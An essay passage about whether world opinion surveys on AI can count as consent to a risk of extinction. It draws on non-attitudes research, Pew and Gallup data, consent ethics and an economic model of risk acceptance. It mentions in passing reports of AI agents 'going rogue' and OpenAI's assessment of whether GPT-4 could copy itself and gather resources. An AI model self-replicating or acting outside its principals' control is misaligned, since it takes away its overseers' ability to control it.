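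Converse argued in 1964 that this pattern fits a model in which some people have an opinion and keep it, while the rest have none and answer at random. They answer because an interviewer has asked and it seems impolite or foolish to have nothing to say. On the question about power and housing, he estimated that less than a fifth of the sample had real opinions.

The model makes the size of the groups easy to calculate. If a share *s* of people have real opinions and the rest toss coins between two answers, then the share who answer the same way twice is

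*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2

If 70% repeat their answer, *s* is 40%. The people who answer at random also pull the total towards an even split. If 80% of the people with real opinions are hopeful, the survey will show 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50, or 62%.

Repeated interviews are the best way to detect non-attitudes, but pollsters also have cheaper methods. They can first ask whether people have an opinion, as Gallup in effect does with its awareness question. They can also ask about something that does not exist. When George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati in the 1970s about an invented "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion.

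Other researchers think Converse was too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of the instability, since a person with a steady view may be unsure which of two badly worded answers fits it. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind first. On that account, answers are meaningful, but their meaning depends on the moment and the wording. Gallup's test interviews fit this view fairly well, because participants had plenty to say and objected only to having to put it in one word.

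It also helps to explain why 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI. At least 43% of Indian adults must have expressed this trust without having reported hearing of AI. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and only 3% chose it. When the question was about the European Union's ability to regulate AI, 17% were unsure and another 14% refused to answer, so Indians evidently will decline to answer when they know little about the regulator. Their trust in India to regulate AI probably reflects a real attitude towards India rather than towards AI.

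Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who presented the poll, makes a similar suggestion about the places where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. He told Gault that high levels of worry and stress in Egypt and Palestine may affect how people there react to AI, though Gallup's data cannot separate the two.

Random answering cannot explain the hope in China. If more than 14% of Chinese respondents had answered at random, more than 7% would have given the pessimistic answer, and the hopeful share could not have reached 93%. But people without an opinion do not necessarily answer at random. They may all give the same safe or optimistic answer, which a single survey cannot distinguish from a settled opinion.

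Steady totals, such as Ipsos's for India before 2026, do not prove that opinions are settled, because people switching in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Pew interviews different people in India, Indonesia and Nigeria each year. Nobody seems to have asked the same Indians or Nigerians the same question about AI twice, so the sizes of Converse's two groups there are unknown.

### What happens when people learn more

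If many opinions are unsettled, it matters how they change as people hear more about AI. Survey data from a single point in time suggest that people become more relaxed. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that, in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more optimistic than those who had heard less. In Germany, 26% of those who had heard a lot were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little or nothing.

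In about half of the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to destroy jobs, partly because those who had heard less were more often unsure. The median share who were unsure about jobs was 34% across middle-income countries, compared with 22% across high-income ones. Learning more about AI seems to make some unsure people pessimistic about jobs, even though it is associated with less concern about AI in general.

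AI use shows a similar but less consistent pattern. In Gallup's American sample, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest unanswered question is whether using AI reassures people or people who already trust it use it more.

Some trends over time contradict the single-year results. In the United States and Sweden, concern about AI has risen fastest among the young, who are the most aware age group in every country where Pew could compare ages. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while it stayed flat or fell among older Americans. In Sweden, the share rose in a single year from 24% to 45% among the young and from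 36% to 43% among those aged 50 and over.

One explanation is that what people hear matters more than how much they hear. American news in 2026 repeatedly carried company insiders' warnings about extinction. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher quoted by Cave, said that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. A Vietnamese and an American who have both "heard a lot" may therefore have heard quite different things. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, suggested to Cave that concern was growing in Singapore as news of AI agents going rogue spread, while people in Vietnam were still mostly excited.

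Experiments can separate the effect of information from differences between people who seek it out and people who don't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. The experiments show that a few headlines can move opinion, though both countries are rich and people there had already heard a great deal about AI.

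A longer exposure clearly shifted opinions at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, surveyed the audience at an event about Soares's book and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after.

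Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one step on the scale, so the mean is a better measure of the change. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

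| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most and also gained the most confidence in their answers. The figures for experts are based on two people who lowered their estimates, so we can conclude little from them.

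The audience was skewed, with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. Nobody took the survey without attending, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from a wish to go along with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two researchers. There were 15 newcomers, nine of whom changed their estimates. An hour of listening to an optimist might well have lowered the audience's estimates.

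Still, the gradient is what Converse would lead us to expect. People with few settled views respond to the latest thing they hear, while people who have thought about a subject for years barely respond. This suggests that opinion in the four countries could move a long way in either direction. Familiarity with AI as a product probably makes newcomers less wary, and hearing the case for catastrophe probably makes them more so. Most Indians and Indonesians in Pew's survey had heard little or nothing about AI, so they would be closer to the first row of the Harvard table than to the last. But the Harvard newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and began with estimates as high as everybody else's, so a farmer in Bihar who hears the same talk might dismiss it.

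Deliberative forums go further by giving people both sides and time to think. Organisers usually survey a representative sample of the population, then send it balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part, so organisers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

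The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run forums of this kind on AI with the technology company Meta. One in October 2024, which included participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, was about how AI agents should behave towards their users, such as how far they should personalise what they do. The forum shows that people in India and Nigeria can deliberate about AI in an organised way, but it does not show what they would conclude about catastrophe, because participants did not weigh a chance of extinction against the benefits of development.

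A forum on that question would need to be fairly large to give a clear answer for each country. With 200 participants and 200 controls, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ten points. The briefing would matter even more than the sample size, because people new to the subject seem to move towards whatever they are told. Its writer would have to decide how much space to give to Hubinger's 10% and how much to the people who think it absurd.

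## Whether a majority can consent for everyone

Suppose pollsters interviewed probability samples in every country, briefed people fairly, stated the odds and the benefits, and found 60% of the world's adults willing to accept the risk of catastrophe. The strong form of the critics' argument would then be false, because no majority would reject the risk. But about 2.3 billion of the world's 5.8 billion adults would not have agreed, and a catastrophe could kill them too. A survey cannot show whether the other 3.5 billion have the right to decide for them.

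### A veto for each person

*Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. Other patients could not overrule her by voting. If AI companies needed this kind of consent, neither a 6% minority nor a 60% majority could give it for everyone.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, considers what would happen if the same rule applied to every risk that people impose on each other. You could forbid anyone to drive in your town, since each car slightly raises your chance of dying in an accident. Your neighbours could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke harms their health. Everyone could block everyone else, which would create "a society of stalemates".

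Without a veto, though, some people must live with a risk they never agreed to. Häggström notes that Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Hansson has since also objected that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal, when they ought to help work out the alternatives. This objection applies to any survey that offers only a choice between racing ahead with AI and stopping.

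The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius is less willing to give up on informed consent for groups. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that in other cases a person's power over the decision should match the interest she has at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to her should not be able to keep others off it if they need it to survive. AI is a hard case for this view because everyone's life is at stake, which seems to give each person something close to a veto, but some sick people may also need AI to survive.

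Hardly anyone concludes from this that consent is irrelevant. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that consent is the most promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks, but that we have to consider other kinds of consent because nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people. Pak-Hang Wong does this in *Consenting to Geoengineering* for deliberate changes to the climate meant to counter global warming, such as spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering resembles advanced AI in one important respect, which is that nobody could opt out of its effects.

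Wong compares explicit consent, which people actually give, with two substitutes. Implied consent is agreement inferred from what a person accepted in a similar situation, and hypothetical consent is what she would agree to under certain conditions.

The reply from world opinion relies on implied consent when it treats enthusiasm for AI products as acceptance of the danger of building superintelligence. Wong's objections to implied consent apply to this inference. It assumes that the risks of using AI products and of building superintelligence are comparable, that people's values as customers also determine their views on catastrophe, and that those values will not change. It also gives power to whoever claims to know how the risks compare, since they can infer everyone's consent without asking.

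Hypothetical consent is no easier to extend to everyone, because fully informed people could still disagree. Hansson points out that people reason about risk in different ways. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome will refuse any chance of extinction, while someone who weighs outcomes by their probability may accept a small chance for a large enough benefit.

### From a poll to a binding vote

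Häggström accepts that the medical model does not suit projects on this scale, but he does not think the companies can therefore proceed without permission. He wants collective consent, which would require voters who understand AI risk and elections in which it is central to the campaigns. "At present, we have none of this," he writes. He adds that the companies' plans would need democratic consent even if no catastrophe followed, because they are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market.

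Swedish law on nuclear waste shows the difference between a favourable poll and collective consent. A municipality can veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory. In 2011 SKB, the company responsible for the waste, applied to build one in Östhammar, north of Stockholm. Polls had shown for years that most residents were in favour, but the municipality consented only when its elected council voted yes in October 2020. Residents knew beforehand who would decide and what a "no" would mean, and opponents had years to persuade their neighbours. Those who still objected could at least move away.

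Someone who tells a pollster that she would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe has no reason to think her answer will decide anything, and the people who disagree with her have not agreed to let 1,000 strangers decide for them. The imaginary survey would be good evidence of how a world vote might go, but nobody has held a world vote, and no institution has the authority to call one.

### Why count people equally

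Organisers of such a vote would have to decide whose votes count and how much. The obvious starting point is one vote per person, since everyone's life is at stake and a life is worth the same in every country.

There is also a mathematical argument for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. Critics of the AI companies can accept the proof and still deny that the two options deserve equal treatment, because people can later reverse a decision not to develop superintelligence, but not a decision to develop it that leads to human extinction.

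Another defence of majorities is that they tend to be right. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is much more reliable than any one member. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, but if each is right 49% of the time, that falls to about 26%. The theorem could give a well-informed majority some authority on how dangerous AI is, but it cannot settle how much danger one person may impose on another, because that isn't a question of fact.

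Hansson describes a case in which the option with fewer expected deaths may still be wrong. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, and sending in the repairman would kill fewer than one. Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair and infringe his rights. If the managers held a vote, he might lose by 10,000 to one, but that would hardly make sending him fairer.

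A majority that accepted the risk from AI would be in a better position than the neighbours, because it would face the danger itself. This is probably the best argument for letting the 60% decide. The argument is weaker if the majority expects to gain much more from AI than the minority does, since the minority would then share the danger but not the reward.

Suppose that each person who accepts the risk expects to gain *g* from going ahead, and each person who refuses expects to lose *l*. If *a* is the share who accept, the total gain exceeds the total loss only when

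*a* / (1 − *a*) > *l* / *g*

If 60% accept, there are 1.5 accepters for each refuser, so the majority's gains outweigh the minority's losses only if each refuser expects to lose less than 1.5 times what each accepter expects to gain. If each refuser expects to lose nine times what each accepter expects to gain, more than 90% would have to accept. Hansson would object that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, so even a net gain would not be enough to justify the risk.

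For the same reasons, the complaint that critics respect the majority only when it agrees with them is mistaken. If permission requires more than a simple majority, critics can consistently say that a majority can refuse the risk for everyone but not accept it for everyone.

### Other ways to count

The weight of the four countries depends on the rule.

| How votes count | Combined weight of China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria | What 60% of adults accepting would amount to |
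|---|---|---|
| One per adult | about 43% | a majority |
| One per state | 4 of 193 members of the United Nations | perhaps a minority of states |
| One per person, children included | about 41% | about 42% of people |
| By years of life at stake | more for India and Nigeria, less for China | more or less than 60%, depending on who accepts |
| By share of AI's benefits | unknown, probably less than 43% | unknown |
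| A floor that protects each person | irrelevant | not enough |

Counting states has a practical justification, because states can sign and enforce treaties. Häggström wants regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. But if each state had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the United Nations, with less than 5% of the world's population, could outvote the other 96.

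Population-weighted votes cast by governments would avoid this problem, but they could approve the risk with the agreement of only about 26% of the world's adults. That would happen if each government cast all its country's votes for whatever most of its adults wanted, countries with just over half of the world's adults each accepted the risk by 51% to 49%, and everyone elsewhere refused it. The four countries would need only a few large partners to reach that half.

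Wong describes a liberal democratic conviction that only people affected by a decision should have a say in it. This usually keeps the vote small, but a catastrophe would affect everyone. Under this rule, the United States has no special claim to decide, even though many frontier developers are based there. It has less than 5% of the world's adults.

Weighting opinions by stake, as Varelius's view suggests, is difficult because people have a stake in both the harm and the benefits AI might bring, and no survey measures both. If the stake is the number of years a person would lose, a twenty-year-old with 55 years left counts for more than three times as much as a seventy-year-old with 15. India and Nigeria would then count for more because their adults are young, and China would count for less. But a seventy-year-old with cancer may have more to gain from AI than a healthy student.

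Weighting votes by share of the benefits would give the developers' shareholders the most votes, which is an absurd way to ask for everyone else's permission. Unequal benefits are a better reason to protect people who would gain little. An engineer in Shanghai and a farmer in Bihar might both weigh outcomes by their probability and lose equally in a catastrophe, while the farmer would gain only a tenth as much from AI. If the engineer would accept up to a 5% chance of catastrophe, the farmer would accept only up to about 0.5%. A national majority can hide this difference within India or China as easily as a world majority can hide it between countries.

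### A floor that no majority may vote away

Democracies commonly protect some rights from majority decisions, and Hansson suggests how this might work for risk. He starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others unless there is good reason to override it, then asks what reason would be good enough.

A risk is not justified just because its total benefits exceed the total risks, since that rule would let a factory poison its neighbours to enrich people far away. But if each person must benefit from each risk she bears, almost all traffic has to stop, because most strangers' driving does not benefit her. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and I may live near a factory whose products you use while you live near one whose products I use. Such exchanges could still leave a lower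 class doing all the dangerous work and only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To rule this out, he requires that each risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal, and AI development does not clearly satisfy it. The farmer in Bihar cannot impose a comparable danger on San Francisco, so there is no exchange of risks. She may benefit from AI, but nobody guarantees her a fair share. The arrangement probably does not work to her advantage if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, though it probably does if the chance is one in a million and AI gives her access to a doctor. The number of other people who have agreed does not affect whether any of these conditions are met.

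A floor could instead be a maximum probability of death, but Hansson, drawing on Robert Nozick, argues that a theory of rights offers no principled way to choose the number. In practice, he writes, the most common proposals for the level below which a lethal risk is of little concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, above 10%, is at least a thousand times 1 in 10,000.

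The comparison is a little unfair, because such limits mark risks too small to worry about, not the highest risk people should accept for a large benefit. A dying patient can sensibly choose surgery with a 10% chance of killing her. But she makes that choice only for herself, and if 40% of patients in her position would refuse the surgery, surgeons do not operate on them.

A floor limits what the four countries can achieve in a vote through their large populations, but it protects them just as much. If most people elsewhere accepted a danger that most Indians refused, India could be outvoted, because it has fewer than one in five of the world's adults, and Indians would need the floor more than anyone.

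### Children, future people and others whom surveys miss

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and pollsters do not interview them. Parents decide many things for their children, but research ethics committees generally let them enrol a child in a study with substantial risks only if the child stands to benefit.

A parent could reasonably argue that her children would benefit from AI too, perhaps more than she would, since they would have longer to enjoy it. But this requires her to judge the risk from her children's point of view, and people seem to see their children's prospects differently from their own. Americans in Public First's poll, for example, were gloomier about the next generation than about themselves. The imaginary survey should therefore ask parents separately about themselves and their children.

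People who do not yet exist cannot be asked, so, as Wong notes, explicit consent would be an impossible requirement if it had to include them. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict inherited genetic changes. The same reasoning would prevent critics of AI from objecting that future people have not agreed, and its defenders from presuming that they would.

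Future people could still matter because of what they stand to lose. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. That is more than a million for each person alive now, so if they all had a vote, the living would have almost no say. Häggström prefers to leave future people out of the argument because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. That seems wise in a dispute over consent, although a majority deciding for everyone would also be deciding whether future people get to exist.

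Surveys also miss some living adults almost completely, such as people in war zones, prisoners and the isolated peoples of the Amazon, who may never have heard of computers. They are too few to change a percentage, but a rule that protects each person would protect them regardless of their number.

### People who leave the matter to their government

Many people may have no view on catastrophe because they expect their government to deal with it. A defender of the companies could call this delegation. We let pilots and surgeons make life-or-death decisions for us without understanding their work, so a person might also delegate the decision about AI without knowing much about it.

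In 2025, Poushter and colleagues asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share who had some or a lot of trust.

| Respondents | Own country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 37% | 27% |

The idea that people leave the matter to their own government best fits India, where 71% had a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI. It also fits Indonesia, where even 69% of those mainly concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it. It does not fit Nigeria, where 37% had little or no such trust and another 15% were unsure.

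Even in India, though, people who trust their government to regulate AI effectively have not agreed to let it accept a danger for them. They presumably expect it to keep them safe, and could fairly say it had betrayed their trust if it allowed a 10% chance of extinction.

Her government also lacks the power to control the risk. India can ban a chatbot or fine a company that does business there, but it cannot stop a company from training a model in California, so trust in the Indian government cannot authorise the risk.

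Trust in the United States is more relevant, because many of the frontier developers are there. Nearly two thirds of Indians and about four fifths of Nigerians trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. These are the defender's best figures, but foreigners cannot vote the American government out if it fails them, and Americans themselves were divided, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI and 47% not.

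The answers also partly reflect people's general opinion of a country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Nigerians trusted the US and China equally, which suggests their answers reflect goodwill towards powerful countries more than a judgement about those countries' AI policies.

Trust in one country does not imply trust in another. In India, 51% of people had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, so even if they had delegated the decision to the US, they would not have accepted a danger created by a Chinese developer.

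Pew did not conduct this survey in China. The Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred government control of AI to company control, but they cannot vote their government out. Wong argues that the kind of consent people find convincing depends on the political order they believe in. Beijing's decisions may count as China's consent for someone who thinks a government can be legitimate without competitive elections, but not for someone who values direct participation.

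Delegation would be a more convincing argument if governments acted on the trust they have. If India's parliament debated the danger and ratified a treaty limiting AI development, the 89% figure would help to show that the treaty represented Indians. But if the figure shows only that people expect protection, it cannot replace such a decision.

### The cost of blocking AI

Suppose the 60% wanted AI for its medicines and the other 40% stopped it. Some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and they would not have agreed to that either. If everyone had a veto, any patient could veto the ban and any objector could veto the development. Hansson acknowledges that actual consent is not much help when every option carries a risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others impose.

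A rough calculation suggests how large the cost could be. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a one-year delay would cost about 6.2 million lives. An extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

6.2 / 8,200 = 0.00076

or about 0.08 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death from its first day, the break-even figure would be only about 0.8 points. People who put the danger at 10% will conclude that a year spent on making AI safer is well worth it, but people who put it at one in a million will conclude that the delay would kill millions for nothing.

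Averages may be a poor guide here. Hansson points out that they work well for road accidents, which are numerous enough for chance to even out, but not for extreme events such as nuclear war. Delay might also fail to reduce the danger, since less careful developers could create the same risk if cautious countries stopped and others did not. This is one of Dario Amodei's arguments against a halt. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world, so an agreement should be possible.

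A minority that blocks AI therefore needs a justification too. Its case is stronger than that of a majority that imposes the risk, because a ban can be lifted but extinction is permanent. The majority could also receive compensation for waiting, such as more public money for medical research, which fits Varelius's suggestion that people whose interests lose out should be compensated. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. However, the ban's effect is just as permanent for a patient who dies during the delay, and compensating her family would not change that.

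How much others lose also depends on what the minority blocks. A ban on superintelligence that left medical AI alone would deprive sick people of much less than a ban on all advanced systems. Nobody knows how many of the cures people hope for could come from narrower tools.

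## Whether uninformed acceptance counts

A majority could hardly authorise a risk that its members had never heard of. In 2025 more than half of Indian adults and nearly four in ten Nigerians did not report having heard of AI, and most of the hopeful answers in the surveys were about products or daily life. Medical ethics has the most detailed account of when one person's consent gives another permission to act. Its rules don't fully fit risks that fall on whole societies, but they offer a first test of whether those hopeful answers count as acceptance.

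### What makes a yes valid

*Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one person allows another to do something to her, under a certain description. The doctor has to disclose the main risks and the alternatives, the patient has to understand them, and she has to choose freely. (She must also be capable of deciding, which we can assume of most adults.)

Whether people have accepted something depends partly on how it was described to them. The philosophers Bromwich and Millum (2013) introduce their theory of consent with a case from 1963, when three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into chronically ill patients. The researchers said the patients had agreed to an injection, but they had not mentioned cancer, so the patients had not agreed to be injected with cancer cells.

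A shopkeeper in Kano, in northern Nigeria, might tell Pew's interviewer that she is more excited than concerned about AI. She would not have learned from Pew's definition of AI, or from Gallup's, that some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. The developers have published warnings of a sort. Häggström points out that OpenAI, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research into the danger. But a surgeon who described an operation's risks only in a technical report would not have disclosed them to the patient.

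Developers also can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody knows the odds. According to *Informed Consent*, ethicists generally accept that people can consent to a trial even if its side effects are unknown because the research is new, as long as the researchers tell them so. A developer could likewise tell the shopkeeper that experts disagree widely, that some of its own staff put the risk above 10%, and that others think this absurd.

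Even in drug trials, many volunteers overestimate the benefits and don't understand that the trial exists to produce knowledge, not to treat them, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. Something similar probably happens with AI. The shopkeeper may think of AI as a helpful service on her phone, when the disputed activity is an attempt to build machines far more capable than people. Bromwich and Millum argue that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand everything that ought to be disclosed. Their argument might excuse some confusion about probabilities, but it can't replace a disclosure that nobody made.

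The shopkeeper was free not to answer, but unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, who can withdraw at any point, she cannot withdraw from a risk that a company in California creates. It is odd to treat her "yes" as permission when saying "no" would have changed nothing.

### When public decisions may discount a preference

A survey answer that doesn't count as consent may still deserve some weight. Governments consider what people want without requiring their formal consent, and a defender of the companies could say that people who are hopeful about AI want it, whatever they know about it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), offers a way to decide which wants public decisions should respect.

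Goodin starts from the liberal principle that each person is the best judge of her own interests. He thinks this is usually true, but only as a generalisation about how people behave, and that it fails in predictable cases. People judge badly when the outcome depends on probabilities, because they tend to assume that "it will never happen to me", and when it lies in the distant future. They also sometimes adjust their wants to what they can get. At least the first two cases apply to an AI catastrophe, which is uncertain and possibly decades away.

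An individual can have good reason to neglect the distant future, because she may be dead by then. Goodin cites a calculation from mid-twentieth-century death rates that the risk of death by itself justified a forty-year-old American in discounting the future by about 0.4% a year, and an Indian of the same age by 2.15%. At those rates, a disaster 30 years away would count at 89% of its full weight for the American and 53% for the Indian. Indians live much longer now, so the gap has narrowed. But a society does not die when its members do, and Goodin argues that such discounts have no place in public decisions. A poor respondent who is unconcerned about a danger in 2055 may therefore be reasonable about her own life and still be a bad guide to what her country should accept.

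He also defends "laundering preferences", which means leaving some of them out when adding up what people want, on grounds that must come from the person's other preferences. Goodin borrows an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, of a driver who knows the dangers and still doesn't bother with a seat belt. The driver needs to be alive and healthy to get anything else he wants, so a law that makes him wear one serves his own deeper wants. People also choose on incomplete information, and then their choices don't accurately reflect their preferences. If the shopkeeper hopes that AI will help her daughter through school, she presumably wants her daughter to be alive, so we take her wishes more seriously if we don't treat her enthusiasm as acceptance of extinction.

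Another reason not to treat customers' answers as votes is that people often apply different standards when they decide together. Goodin reports a study of village meetings in Thailand, where people voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because they came to care more about the community's interests as they talked. Ipsos asks people about products, and according to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that democracies may sometimes override the preferences people express as consumers.

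Goodin's argument has a weak point when applied to AI, because it depends on who does the laundering. He trusts public officials with it because voters can judge them afterwards and remove them if they have misread the public's interests. Indian voters can't remove Sam Altman or a professor in Gothenburg, and after an extinction nobody would be left to judge anyone.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

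Scholars have written a lot about how people adjust their wants to their circumstances. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named the idea after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied it to poverty. He cited a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which about 48% of widowers near Calcutta described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, and Sen concluded that they had learned not to complain. He and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum inferred that governments should not measure people's well-being by how satisfied they say they are.

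This literature mostly weighs against discounting hope about AI in India and Nigeria, though critics of the AI companies might want to use it that way. Deprived people learn to want less, but somebody in Kano who expects AI to transform her life wants more. If adaptation affects her answer at all, she may be underestimating what better medicine and schooling could do for her.

Adaptation could still affect how people see danger, because someone used to floods, malaria and dangerous roads may regard one more threat as normal. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it for AI. In GlobeScan's survey, young Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious" exactly as often as young Americans did.

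Poverty can also distort a choice without changing what anyone wants. A man who sells a kidney to pay a debt may fully understand the operation and hate the idea, but his other options are worse. A buyer who takes advantage of this does something questionable even if the man signs a consent form. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that outsiders who are suspicious of a deprived person's choices should talk with her rather than overrule her. For AI, that would mean asking Indians and Nigerians about the danger, which pollsters have hardly done.

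### Voters, literacy and paternalism

Democracies have long counted uninformed opinions in elections. When India held its first general election in 1951–52, fewer than one in five Indians could read. The country gave every adult a vote anyway and put party symbols on the ballot boxes so that voters could tell them apart. Few people now think that those illiterate voters should not have voted, or that a farmer who doesn't understand monetary policy should lose his vote.

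The comparison is strong, but elections have features that opinion polls lack. The voters of 1952 knew they were choosing a government. The parties had spent months telling them what was at stake, and voters could choose differently five years later. We accept ignorance in elections partly because the procedure keeps correcting it. None of this applies to a respondent who hears a question, answers it in ten seconds and never learns that somebody in another country has cited her as a supporter of superintelligence. So the example supports giving Indians an equal vote on AI risk, if anyone ever holds one, but it doesn't justify treating their answers to other questions as votes.

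The charge of paternalism is more serious because discounting the judgement of people in poor countries has an ugly history, and a Nigerian told that her hope is too ignorant to count has reason to hear the same attitude. Goodin quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests. But Mill spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and wrote in *On Liberty* that his principle of liberty did not cover what he called "backward states of society".

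The charge of paternalism is only partly right. Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good, and Goodin observes that the case for leaving people alone is strongest when only they will suffer from their mistakes. Anyone who accepts a risk of extinction accepts it for her neighbours too, so refusing to act on her acceptance protects them as well as her. But the charge does apply to any critic who assumes that Nigerians would be as frightened as he is if they understood. They might understand him and still think the gamble was worth taking.

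### Why poorer people might reasonably accept more risk

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the best reason for thinking so. His model has AI raise everybody's consumption by a fraction *g* each year it runs, with a chance δ each year that it kills everyone. It is worth running for another year as long as the gain exceeds the expected loss:

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption and *v*(*c*) is what a year of her life is worth to her, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v*(*c*) at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000.

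How *v* changes with income depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. In the simplest version, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, whether it takes her from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. If the average American's consumption counts as 1, then

*v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*

For someone who lives on a tenth of the American average, or $4,000 a year, *v* is 6 + ln 0.1, or about 3.7. Suppose that AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 2% yearly chance of extinction. The average American's expected loss is 0.02 × 6, or 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% she gains, so she wants to stop at once. The poorer person's expected loss is only 7.4%, so she wants to go on. She stays in favour until her consumption reaches about 37% of the American average, where *v* is 5. That takes 13 years, over which the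 cumulative chance of extinction is 23%.

| Log utility, AI growth of 10% a year | Consumption of $40,000 | Consumption of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 | 3.7 |
| Years of AI wanted at a 1% yearly risk | 40 | 63 |
| Total chance of extinction accepted | 33% | 47% |
| Years of AI wanted at a 2% yearly risk | 0 | 13 |
| Total chance of extinction accepted | 0% | 23% |

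The two people in this example know the same facts and have the same attitude to risk. They disagree because extra money is worth more to one of them. Jones gives only the American column, but he concludes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, quotes him saying more plainly that an extra thousand dollars "is really valuable when you're poor".

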